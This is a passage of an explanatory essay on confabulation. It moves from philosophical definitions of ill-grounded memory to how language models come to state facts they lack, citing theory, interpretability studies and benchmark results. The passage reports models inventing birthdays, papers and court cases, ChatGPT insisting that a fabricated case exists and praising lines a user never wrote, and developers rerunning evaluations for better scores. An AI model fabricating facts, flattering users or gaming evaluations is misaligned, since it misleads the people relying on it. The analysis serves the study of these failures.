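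These people could not discover by introspection why the arm felt foreign. They learned about the suggestion only when the experimenters explained the study afterwards. In The Brains Blog's *Confabulatory explanations*, Bortolotti calls such ignorance "faultless" and confirms that she and Cox rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody is obliged to know what they cannot find out. If the hypnotised participants could not have known that their reasons were ill-grounded, then it is false that they should have known it, and by Hirstein's definition they were not confabulating. Bernecker makes the same objection.

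Its force depends on what the person is unable to know. Bortolotti grants that people in these situations should usually be aware that they are saying something false, though they can't know the true explanation. She mentions participants who, because of hypnotic suggestion, denied that the face in the mirror was theirs and said that the stranger's eyes were a different colour. They could have looked again and discovered that the claim about eye colour was groundless without knowing about the hypnotist, and Hirstein's fifth condition requires no more than that. This reply is harder to apply to the arm. If the arm really felt heavy or stuck, the participant had some evidence for her reason and no obvious way to find out what had caused the feeling.

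Hirstein's patients seem to be in the same position, because the damage that makes them confabulate also prevents them from noticing that they are confabulating. If inability excuses the hypnotised participants, it also excuses C, and then even the standard cases would not meet the definition. Hirstein addresses this in a passage of *Brain Fiction* that Murray and Finocchiaro cite. His "should" is the one we use when we say that a car in good order should move down the road. A car with a broken engine can't move, but it still isn't doing what it should. In this sense C should know that his story about last year is ill-grounded, even though he can't and nobody blames him.

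The reply works for patients but makes matters worse for healthy people. Bernecker points to shoppers who praise the quality of one of several identical pairs of stockings when they actually chose it for its position. If healthy minds normally have no access to such causes, the shoppers' minds are working properly, so they fail the fifth condition and don't count as confabulating. Hirstein cannot easily accept this, because he thinks that normal people confabulate too. Bernecker considers adding that the person should know "under normal conditions". But in many normal conditions, such as when people act on unconscious stereotypes, the person could not know. Excluding such cases would mean reading "normal" as "not confabulating", which makes the definition circular.

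Murray and Finocchiaro treat confabulation in healthy people as the central case. They describe it as a kind of wilful ignorance with social uses, and they deny that it is a malfunction.

The fifth condition excludes some ill-grounded beliefs that aren't confabulations. Someone who reads the time from a clock that stopped yesterday has an ill-grounded belief, doesn't know it is ill-grounded and may be quite confident. She isn't confabulating, and the natural explanation is that she could not have been expected to suspect the clock. Without the fifth condition, the definition would be simpler but would need another way to exclude her.

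### Memories without grounds

Bernecker's most serious objection is to the third condition, which any definition based on poor grounds must keep in some form. He argues that justification does not distinguish genuine memory from confabulation, because a genuine memory can be unjustified and a confabulation can be justified.

Bernecker's example of an unjustified memory is Jill, who once learned that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. Later, as a joke, her friends tell her that it happened in 1964 and show her convincing but misleading evidence. Jill still believes that it was 1963. Epistemologists call the friends' evidence a defeater, meaning information that takes away a belief's justification even if the belief is true. Since Jill cannot answer the evidence, she is no longer justified in her belief and no longer knows the date, but Bernecker maintains that she still remembers it.

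Jill certainly isn't confabulating, but her case counts against Hirstein's account only if "ill-grounded" means "unjustified". He introduces the third condition as a reference to the fault that produced the flawed answer. Jill's memory has no such fault, because it has kept the right date since she learned it. The problem with her belief comes entirely from her friends. She also remembers a public fact, whereas the dispute about memory and confabulation mostly concerns events in a person's own past.

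Bernecker argues that confabulations can be justified under coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by fitting well with the person's other beliefs. If MG's other beliefs agreed with his story about the friend at the hospital, a coherentist would have to call the story justified. A defender of Hirstein could take this as a reason to reject coherentism, which has long faced the objection that it would count consistent fiction as justified. Hirstein holds that a belief is justified only if it comes from a reliable process and the person has no other reliable process available that would have stopped her believing it. Bernecker concedes that confabulations are very unlikely to be justified by that standard.

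Bernecker gives one more example, for those who tie justification to reliability. When people remember a picture, they often recall a little more of the scene than it showed, an effect known as boundary extension. The added strip is an error about the picture but tends to be an accurate guess about the place, so Bernecker presents it as a confabulation from a reliable process. This is his weakest case, because boundary extension is an ordinary feature of healthy memory, and if it were confabulation, a large share of everyday memories would be too. Earlier in the same paper, he also lists boundary extension among the memory processes that preserve truth, and confabulation among those that change it.

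### A missing link with the past

Bernecker proposes that mnemonic confabulation differs from remembering in its causal history. He starts from C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher's 1966 causal theory of memory. On this theory, someone remembers an event only if her present representation of it was caused in the right way by her earlier one.

Martin and Deutscher motivated the theory with the case of Kent, who is in a car accident and then loses his memory of it in a second accident. A hypnotist later gives Kent the belief that he was in an accident at a certain time and place, and by coincidence the description fits the first accident exactly. Kent's belief is true, and he did witness the event, but he does not remember it, because witnessing it played no part in causing his present belief.

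Bernecker makes the idea precise with a counterfactual. In genuine remembering, if the person's past representation of the event had been different, they would now seem to remember something correspondingly different. In confabulation, the apparent memory doesn't depend on a past representation in this way. Either the person had no past representation of the event, or they had one but would have the same apparent memory without it.

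Bernecker uses the example of Jane to argue that remembering requires more than some causal connection to the past. Jane is severely depressed, and her memory turns every friendly encounter into an unfriendly one without her noticing. She meets Jennifer, who openly dislikes her, and later seems to remember that Jennifer disliked her. The apparent memory is true, and the meeting caused it. But Jane would have the same apparent memory if she had thought at the time that Jennifer liked her. Bernecker does not count it as remembering because it matches the past only by accident.

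The account handles veridical confabulation well because it describes this kind of lucky match. Its result is stranger if Kent's hypnotist would have implanted the belief only if it were true, since Kent's apparent memory then does depend on what happened to him. Bernecker is inclined to say that odd causal routes like this are compatible with remembering, provided the apparent memory would have changed along with a wide range of changes in the past representation. Many people will think that Kent has only been told what happened and doesn't remember it.

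Real patients raise a different difficulty, because most of their stories draw on things that did happen, at another time. If C had worked as a baker thirty years ago, he would presumably have told the doctors in London about a year at the bakery, and his apparent memory would then depend on a past experience. Bernecker can answer that it is not the corresponding experience, since C was talking about last year and no experience from that year led to what he said. This seems right, but it means that the causal account must first specify which event a person is trying to recall. A confabulation lacks a causal link to that event, though it may have strong links to others.

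A doctor would also find it hard to apply the test, because nobody can alter a patient's past to see whether her memory changes. Bernecker replies that researchers can look for signs of dependence by changing one variable and observing another. They can do this for a type of memory, such as memories of word lists, but not for one patient's memory of a particular day.

### An unreliable process

Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, rejects the causal theory and defends simulationism, the view that remembering is a form of imagining. The same brain system constructs scenes from the past, possible future scenes, and scenes that could have happened but didn't. It constructs future scenes without a stored record of them, and Michaelian thinks it can construct past scenes that way too. On his view, remembering differs from merely imagining the past because the process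 is reliable.

He calls a process reliable if it tends to produce mostly accurate representations under normal conditions, so a reliable process can still have a run of bad luck. Confabulation occurs when the process is unreliable. If an unreliable process happens to produce an accurate representation, the confabulation is veridical.

Michaelian illustrates this with SD, a patient of Dalla Barba's who had suffered a severe head injury. Asked what he had done the day before, SD said he had won a running race and been awarded a piece of meat, which someone put on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once injured that knee in a race. His memory system was combining pieces of different events in a way that was unlikely to produce a true account of the previous day. This description also fits C, whichever past experience his story corresponds to, because a process that moves jobs from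 thirty years ago into last year will usually produce a false account.

Michaelian excludes a type of case that others regard as typical. In "lost in the mall" experiments, psychologists ask healthy people to imagine a childhood episode in detail, and some later mistake what they imagined for a memory. These people were not trying to represent a real event when they first constructed the scene, so their imagination did not fail. Their error came later, when they mistook the scene's source, whereas in SD's case the construction itself had failed.

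Bernecker treats Michaelian's account as a version of the view that confabulations are unjustified, and objects to it with the cases of Jill and of boundary extension. Michaelian has since replied that reliability is not the same as justification. Whether a coffee machine reliably makes drinkable coffee is a matter of fact, and it doesn't settle whether anyone may drink it. Similarly, Jill's memory can be reliable even though her friends' evidence makes her belief unjustified, so his account correctly implies that she remembers. He denies that boundary extension is confabulation.

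The reply to the case of Jill is convincing, but Bernecker's second criticism is harder to answer. He asks what explains why memory is so often accurate if it needs no causal link with the past. A simulationist can say that most actual memories do involve such links, even though the links are not essential. But then the links seem to explain the reliability that the theory depends on, at least in ordinary remembering.

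It also matters which process has to be reliable, a question epistemologists call the generality problem. C's recall may be fairly good for his early career and very poor for last year, so its reliability depends on how broadly one describes the process. Michaelian's later work clarifies that he means the process used on a given occasion, and that a patient with a damaged memory may sometimes use a reliable process and really remember. Hirstein, however, is willing to call the answer "Tuesday" a confabulation partly because the patient generally confabulates. They would disagree about such a patient if he had read the date on a newspaper that morning and retained it.

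In the same later work, Michaelian added a second level for monitoring. A person may have an unreliable memory but good judgement about it, and reject most of the false memories that come to mind. He treats this as a milder form of confabulation than the full form, in which both levels fail. The treated patients in Granada seem to have moved some way towards the milder form.

### Four ways of seeming to remember

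Robins, who defends the causal theory, worked out how confabulation relates to other errors. She first classified cases by whether the person has retained information from the event and whether their representation of it is accurate.

| | Information retained from the event? | Accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering | Yes | Yes |
| Misremembering | Yes | No |
| Relearning | No | Yes |
| Confabulating | No | No |

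In well-known experiments on misremembering, people study a list of related words, such as "hospital", "sick" and "nurse", and later recall a word like "doctor" that was not on it. They could hardly make that mistake if they had retained nothing from the list. In relearning, someone forgets an event, reads about it in her diary, and later mistakes what she read for a memory of the event.

Michaelian objects that the table has too few rows. A veridical confabulation is accurate and retains nothing, so it falls in the same row as relearning. And if the diary was wrong, the woman who relearns from it falls in the row for confabulation, though she has invented nothing. Robins has accepted the point about veridical confabulation. In her revised account, someone remembers only if the event took place, her representation fits it, and the representation has the right causal history. Someone confabulates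 when what she seems to remember has no relation to any event in her past, or only a coincidental likeness to one. Taken strictly, "any event" would mean that C and SD do not confabulate, because their stories have much to do with their pasts. The definition works better if it refers only to the event that the person seems to remember.

Baysan (2018), in *Memory, Confabulation, and Epistemic Failure*, argues that a state can fail all three of Robins's conditions without being a confabulation. He also requires the failure to be a failing of the person or of her memory system. Suppose a surgeon could write a memory of a balloon flight directly into a healthy woman's brain. No flight took place, so the memory matches no past event and nothing links her to one. But her memory system would be working properly when it retrieved what the surgeon had put there.

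Baysan's requirement brings back something like Hirstein's fifth condition. It is compatible with faultless ignorance, because a person's memory system can fail without the person being at fault. It still has trouble with cases in which the system isn't failing either, such as the shoppers and their stockings.

### One phenomenon or two?

The accounts of Bernecker, Michaelian and Robins apply only to memory. A paralysed man who says that his arthritis is bothering him is not trying to recall anything, so it makes no sense to ask which past event his claim depends on. Hirstein's definition covers him as well as C. Robins gives three reasons for her view that this breadth is a mistake, and that mnemonic and broad confabulation are different phenomena with the same name.

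Her first point is that writers on broad confabulation look for the fault in the system as a whole, and they allow for true confabulations because a faulty system will occasionally get something right. She defines a mnemonic confabulation as a fault in how one apparent memory came about, which could occur on a single occasion in someone whose memory is otherwise excellent.

She also argues that broad confabulations are ill-grounded, while mnemonic ones are not. Broad confabulations are mostly explanations, such as a reason for a choice or an excuse for bumping into furniture, and nothing supports them. Seeming to remember an event, by contrast, is itself at least some ground for thinking that it happened.

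The third reason is that being told the facts can enable someone to give a good explanation, but it can't restore a lost memory. A blind patient who denies his blindness could in principle learn of it from a bracelet, and then correctly explain why he walked into a table. His explanation would be perfectly good, however he came by it. If a friend tells someone what happened at a party she has forgotten, she relearns it but still does not remember the party.

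The first reason identifies a real difference between the definitions, but the other two are less persuasive. Seeming to remember is a ground only in a weak sense, since it supports a belief as long as there is no reason to distrust it. A broad confabulator may have a similar ground if her invented reason strikes her as her reason. The argument about recovery conflates regaining a lost memory with ceasing to confabulate. A patient may be unable to regain the memory but can still stop confabulating, which is roughly what happened in Granada.

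Robins accepts that the two can occur together. A patient who "remembers" taking a bicycle ride during months he spent in hospital is confabulating in the mnemonic sense. If he then defends the story with further inventions, he is also confabulating in the broad sense. Robins is at least right that an account of one kind may not apply to the other, since memories and reasons need different grounds.

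### What a confabulator must have

Under Hirstein's conditions, a confabulator must be able to claim things, believe them, and be more or less confident of them. She must also be the kind of being that could find out that a thought of hers is ill-grounded, because otherwise the fifth condition could not apply to her.

For Bernecker and Robins, a person can confabulate without saying anything aloud, but must be in a state of seeming to remember. Robins also requires that state to be directed at a particular event in the person's own past. Something with no past of its own, or no way of representing one, could not confabulate in Robins's sense, however many groundless statements it made.

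Michaelian's account is the least demanding. It requires a process that constructs representations of the past and is supposed to get them right, but usually gets them wrong. The person need not assert the result, and in the milder form of confabulation she does not believe it. Baysan adds only that the person or her memory must have a proper way of working and have departed from it.

A being without beliefs therefore cannot confabulate by Hirstein's definition. Michaelian's leaves the possibility open, but his account is about memory. Extending it to a system that answers questions about court cases would require identifying another process in that system and showing that its function is to be accurate.

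## How does a language model come to state what it has no information about?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe asking the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. The researchers also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, though ChatGPT named the right university.

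Kalai and colleagues attribute answers a model has no information to support to the statistics of training and to how developers score tests. Other researchers have looked inside the networks for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or declines.

### Errors from error-free text

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict ordinary text. The result is called a base model. Kalai and colleagues ask whether a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. It could avoid errors by only repeating its training documents, or by always producing "I don't know". But either way it would be bad at matching the probabilities of the language as a whole, which is what pretraining rewards.

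The argument connects two tasks, generating a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E. Now make up a test in which half the items come from the training text, and so are valid, and half are errors picked at random from E. Use the model as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv (for "is it valid?") is the share of items it misjudges, then

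err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, the −log *p* penalty could be lowered by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a common factor and rescaling the rest to match, and training would move the parameters that way. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right.

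The bound follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of all errors it accepts can't exceed the model's probability of generating one of them. If it rejects valid statements, some of the training text lies below the threshold. Because δ is small, about as much of the model's output lies there too. Each valid statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so very little of that output can be valid, and the rest is errors. The bound has a factor of 2 because each kind of item makes up half the test.

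Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. Leaving "I don't know" aside, there is one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A well-fitted model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so when used as a classifier it rejects them all. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, so err_iiv is one half. The bound then implies that at least 1 − 1/364 of the model's answers will be wrong, or 99.7 per cent, which is how often a random date is wrong.

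The bound applies to any method of fitting the distribution of a language, whether or not the model produces one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. So it is a mistake to explain a chatbot's invented facts by saying that it "only predicts the next word".

A model can misjudge whether a statement is valid for reasons other than missing information. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. The question contained the answer, but the model receives tokens instead of letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, counts correctly by first spelling the word out. A model may also repeat a falsehood from its training text, in which case its answer has a source, though the source may not be good grounds for it. A birthday absent from the training data is the clearest case of missing information,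 because no pattern in the rest of the data predicts it.

### Birthdays that appear once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the training text itself to estimate how much is missing from it. Suppose the text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20 per cent of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays have not yet appeared, because a source that keeps producing new names probably has many more.

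Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate is at least about as high as this share of once-only facts. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once in training, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts δ, a further 2/364 for birthdays, and a statistical allowance of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18 per cent. With a million it is only about 8 per cent, so 20 per cent is a good approximation only for very large training sets. They also prove that some calibrated method would get no more than roughly 20 per cent wrong, so the bound is close to the best such a model can achieve.

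The model may well correctly reproduce the birthdays that appear only once in its training data. The number of these birthdays gives an estimate of how many are missing from the data, and the guaranteed errors concern the missing ones.

The theorem assumes that people ask about things in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Real questions can be harder than this assumption implies. Schwartz, for example, wanted decisions that supported a particular argument, and there was no guarantee that any court had issued one.

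A mathematical account of hallucination also needs a definition of error, which again could be based on falsehood or on poor grounds. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. Under this definition, a lucky guess that is true but absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, while a false sentence copied from Wikipedia does not. The 2025 paper instead defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. It can treat the two definitions together because it assumes that the training text is entirely true, so a false statement can't have come from it. Real training text contains falsehoods, and a model that repeats one hallucinates under the 2025 definition but not under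 the earlier one.

### Why later training does not remove the guesses

Most tests of language models favour guessing over not answering, the opposite of what the therapist in Granada advised her patients. The usual marking scheme gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even an answer with a 1 per cent chance of being right is therefore worth 0.01 points on average, while an abstention is worth nothing.

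Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth had a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing made-up claims.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

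p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70 per cent chance loses 0.2. At exactly 75 per cent, guessing and abstaining come out equal.

The change can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might both have the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right.

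| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right-or-wrong score | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Guessing model | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |

Developers clearly want high scores, so the first scheme pushes them towards the guessing model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) describes "benchmaxxing", a known industry practice of rerunning evaluations under different conditions to get the best result. But Kalai and colleagues show only what the marking rewards. They do not measure how much it has shaped any actual model, and outsiders would find that hard to do because developers rarely publish the details of their later training.

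Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams. A bluffing student is not confabulating in Hirstein's sense, because he has little confidence in his answer and knows it. The incentives explain why a model guesses, but they don't show whether anything in the model corresponds to the student's awareness that he is guessing.

### The signal that a name is familiar

Later training teaches models to decline some questions. In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this. They described the network's activity in terms of features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as sport or a particular person.

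When the researchers gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the format of a chat, it continued with "Pickleball". It had no information about any Michael Batkin, but the name of a sport normally follows such words. When they put the question in a chat, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

A group of "can't answer" features caused the apology. These features are active by default in a chat, and unfamiliar names make them more active. Features that respond to familiar people and topics suppress them. For example, Michael Jordan's name activates features connected with him, which in turn activate "known answer" features. These suppress the default refusal, and the model answers "Basketball".

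The researchers tested this account by changing the features. When they turned up the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess, instead of apologising. When they turned them down in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The researchers also found an error of this kind that they had not induced. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them heavily, Haiku eventually declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Haiku declined from the start, but it invented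 a paper when they turned the features up.

A model that recognizes a name usually also has the particular fact it is asked for, but the Karpathy case suggests that recognizing the name can switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact. Confabulation would then be most likely for people and subjects that are somewhat familiar, because the model refuses when a name is completely unknown and probably has the fact when a name is very famous.

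The researchers acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Turning up the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. They generally had to push features far beyond their normal activity to get interesting effects, which suggests that other parts of the network also matter. Refusal signals also depend on more than what information is available. In related work on a Haiku model, an "I don't know" feature became more active when the model played the part of a child, even though the model answered correctly without the role.

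### A direction for making things up

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) looked for a similar signal in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They use "confabulation" specifically for inventing facts about unknown things. For example, they asked the model for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist, and it listed headaches, facial pain, and numbness in the arms or legs.

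The researchers wrote questions in eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and legal matters. Some were about well-known things and others about invented or unknown ones. For each question, they recorded the network's state at its fourteenth layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, just before it produced the first word of the answer. After simplifying the data, they subtracted the average state for known things from the average for unknown things. The result is a direction in the space of possible states.

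A simple classifier working on the simplified states could tell the two groups apart, often even in categories it had not been trained on. Trained only on the celebrity questions, it classified 95.8 per cent of the other questions correctly. Training on only the protein questions gave 93.9 per cent, but training on only the medical questions gave 51.2 per cent, close to chance. The states differ before the answer starts, and Ardoin and colleagues conclude that confabulation is mainly a reaction to the question and that the details follow as the model writes.

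They then added multiples of the celebrity direction to the network's state while it answered questions in the other categories. Pushing the state one way made Llama3 invent less. Asked about the imaginary disorder, it replied that there was no such condition. Pushing the other way made it invent a new list of symptoms, including gradual loss of movement and changes in bone shape. Moderate changes left answers about real things largely intact, but extreme ones made the model deny knowledge of real things too. Another language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers 95 per cent of the time.

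The direction has to do with how the network responds when a question calls for a fact, not only with whether a name is known. When the researchers set up the classifier with questions that need no facts about the person, such as "What is the last letter of 'Marie Curie'?", it was close to chance on the original questions. Ardoin and colleagues admit that the direction may combine several things, such as an unknown topic and a tendency towards creative writing. They found similar directions in three other models.

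An intervention can change how often a model refuses without acting on the part that tracks what the model has information about. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found that altering a single feature did not improve the match between refusals and missing answers. Removing 200 features had a strong effect, but a check of the answers showed that it had made the model confabulate more. Wrong answers about known things rose from 62 to 77 per cent, and correct ones fell from 8 per cent to zero. Ardoin and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by also checking answers about real things, and the asymmetry they found is evidence that their direction is at least partly specific to invention.

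### How often current models do it

The clearest recent figures come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in law, health, business, software and other fields. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from different developers, runs the test and reports the percentage of questions each model answers correctly. It also reports a net score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and does not penalize abstentions. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as correct ones, so this is in effect the corrected marking rule with t = 0.5. The company's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

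Claude Fable 5.2, on its highest setting, has the best net score, 67, with 79 per cent of its answers correct, which implies that about 12 per cent were wrong and about 9 per cent were partial or withheld. So when it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, so whatever their accuracy, they can't have answered more than about four questions in a hundred wrongly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, is third at 8 per cent. A low rate evidently does not require knowing many facts, and a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero.

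Progress has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so an easier test does not explain the rise to 67.

Developers' own reports show the same trade-off between answering and abstaining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares Mythos 5.1 with the earlier Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without outside sources. The newer model abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, the company tested the model covered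 by that card on three sets of questions, without web search or other tools, and marked answers as correct, incorrect or uncertain.

Not all such reports are usable. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gave "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test and left out even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of a difference between two scores is due to chance.

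Even the better figures measure confabulation only roughly. A wrong answer may come from a false source or a misread question, and a lucky guess counts as correct. The questions are also deliberately hard, so Fable's 12 per cent does not estimate how often it misleads people in ordinary use.

### Are these errors inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates, contrary to several writers' claim that language models always will. A calculator combined with a fixed list of questions and answers could give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. The bound on base models does not rule out this system, because its δ is large. Its replies do not match the probabilities of ordinary language, and a finished assistant's replies do not have to match them either. "I don't know" is a valid reply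 even to a question that no computer could answer in a reasonable time, such as a request to break a strong cipher.

The reply refutes the claim that errors are logically unavoidable, but a lookup table is far from being a useful assistant. Other theoretical work, which Kalai and colleagues cite, shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that abstains enough to avoid every invalid statement therefore also leaves out some valid ones. A search engine reduces the number of facts a model lacks, but when a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or abstain, and right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing.

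The low rates of the two Gemini models show that abstention can work in a general-purpose system, at least on short factual questions. How many correct answers a system loses by abstaining depends on how well its refusals match the facts it lacks. Haiku's refusals depended partly on whether a name was familiar, which worked for Michael Batkin but failed for Andrej Karpathy.

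## Does a language model assert anything?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed to Andrej Karpathy a paper he did not write, it produced a false sentence. Whether it met Hirstein's first condition for confabulation depends on whether it also made a claim. Philosophers usually discuss this as a question about assertion.

People can say things without asserting them, as actors do. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" does not assert that it is raining, although those words have their usual meaning in her sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* explains that the logician Gottlob Frege used the term "assertoric force" for what is missing here. Assertoric force requires more than presenting something as true, since an out-of-date label on a bottle does that too, and nobody is telling anyone anything by it. A chatbot's sentence might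 be an assertion, or it might be more like the label.

### Beliefs, commitments and rules

Philosophers disagree about what assertion requires besides uttering words. On one view, the speaker must express a belief. In Paul Grice's demanding version, she must intend her hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to treat that recognition as part of his reason for believing. Liars assert things too, so expressing a belief can't require having it. But Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find it plausible that an asserter must at least be capable of believing or disbelieving what she says.

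Another view, which Marsili describes as influential in *The definition of assertion*, is that asserting something involves a commitment to its truth. People normally expect the speaker to defend the statement against reasonable challenges, give reasons for it, not contradict it a moment later, and withdraw it if it turns out to have no support.

Timothy Williamson compares assertion to a game, which exists only because it has rules. In his view, the rule for assertion is that one must assert only what one knows. An utterance can break the rule and still be an assertion, just as a footballer who handles the ball is still playing football. So even if ChatGPT should not have told Schwartz that *Varghese* existed, it may still have asserted it. On this view, that depends on whether the rule applies to ChatGPT at all, as it does to a careless witness but not to an actor on a stage.

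### What a speaker needs in order to assert properly

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence for Williamson's rule. The rule would explain why a listener may ask "How do you know?" even when the speaker has said nothing about knowing. It would also explain why many people think it improper to state flatly, before the draw, that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds, since many also think that nobody knows it will. But the rule is so strict that the traveller with the timetable breaks it if she tells a friend that the 9:15 is coming when the railway has cancelled it. Williamson's defenders have to say that she has a good excuse.

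A weaker rule would be to assert only what one believes. Confabulating patients follow this rule, assuming they believe what they say, so it can't explain what is wrong with C's statement that he worked on aircraft last year.

Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects the knowledge rule and ties proper assertion to what it is reasonable to believe. In one of her examples, Stella, a devoutly Christian schoolteacher, believes in creationism on faith. Stella recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, although she does not believe it. Lackey thinks Stella has done nothing wrong as a speaker, and many philosophers agree. It would be reasonable for Stella to believe what she says, and that is partly why she says it.

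John Turri has defended the knowledge rule against such examples. In his experiments, most people who read stories like Stella's thought that the speaker believed what she said, even when the story stated that she did not. Turri has also suggested that Stella speaks for her school rather than herself. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, replies that the readers were rejecting part of the story, so their answers don't bear on the story as written. Tebben answers Turri's other suggestion with the example of Bruno, who is depressed and believes that his life will be miserable. Bruno considers his loving family and steady job and tells his wife, in earnest, that he has a happy future. Bruno speaks only for himself. Tebben accepts that people can properly assert what they don't believe, and tries to save the knowledge rule by arguing that knowledge requires commitment to a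 truth but not belief in it.

If Stella asserts without believing, then an honest speaker can meet Hirstein's first condition without meeting his second. That would leave a little room for a machine that asserts things and believes nothing. But Stella has many other beliefs, including the beliefs about the evidence that she relies on in class, so her case doesn't show that something with no beliefs at all could assert.

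### A false sentence, whoever the speaker

The views about machines are easier to compare on a single example, such as *Varghese* and ChatGPT's later reply that the case "does indeed exist".

The most modest view is only that a language model's words have meaning. Stone and Stojnić (2026) defend it in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. Many of Grice's followers hold that words mean something on a given occasion only if the speaker has the right intentions, and some writers conclude that a chatbot's output merely looks meaningful. Stone and Stojnić argue that even people's words don't need such intentions to have meaning. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say that rats do. She did not intend the word "rats", but she has said something false and would lose the point in a trivia contest. On their account, the word she used depends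 on which entry in her mental vocabulary produced it, and on that entry's history back to whoever coined the word. They think training gives a language model something comparable. A model learns to treat "racket" differently near "tennis" and near "din", and it learns both words spelled "racket" from text by people who were using them.

On this view, the reply about *Varghese* is an English sentence with its ordinary meaning, and it is false. Stone and Stojnić discuss a similar exchange from 2025, in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT praised lines she had never written, and she pointed this out. Calling the lines fabricated makes sense only if the words around them mean what they appear to mean. But Stone and Stojnić explicitly leave open whether ChatGPT itself meant or asserted anything.

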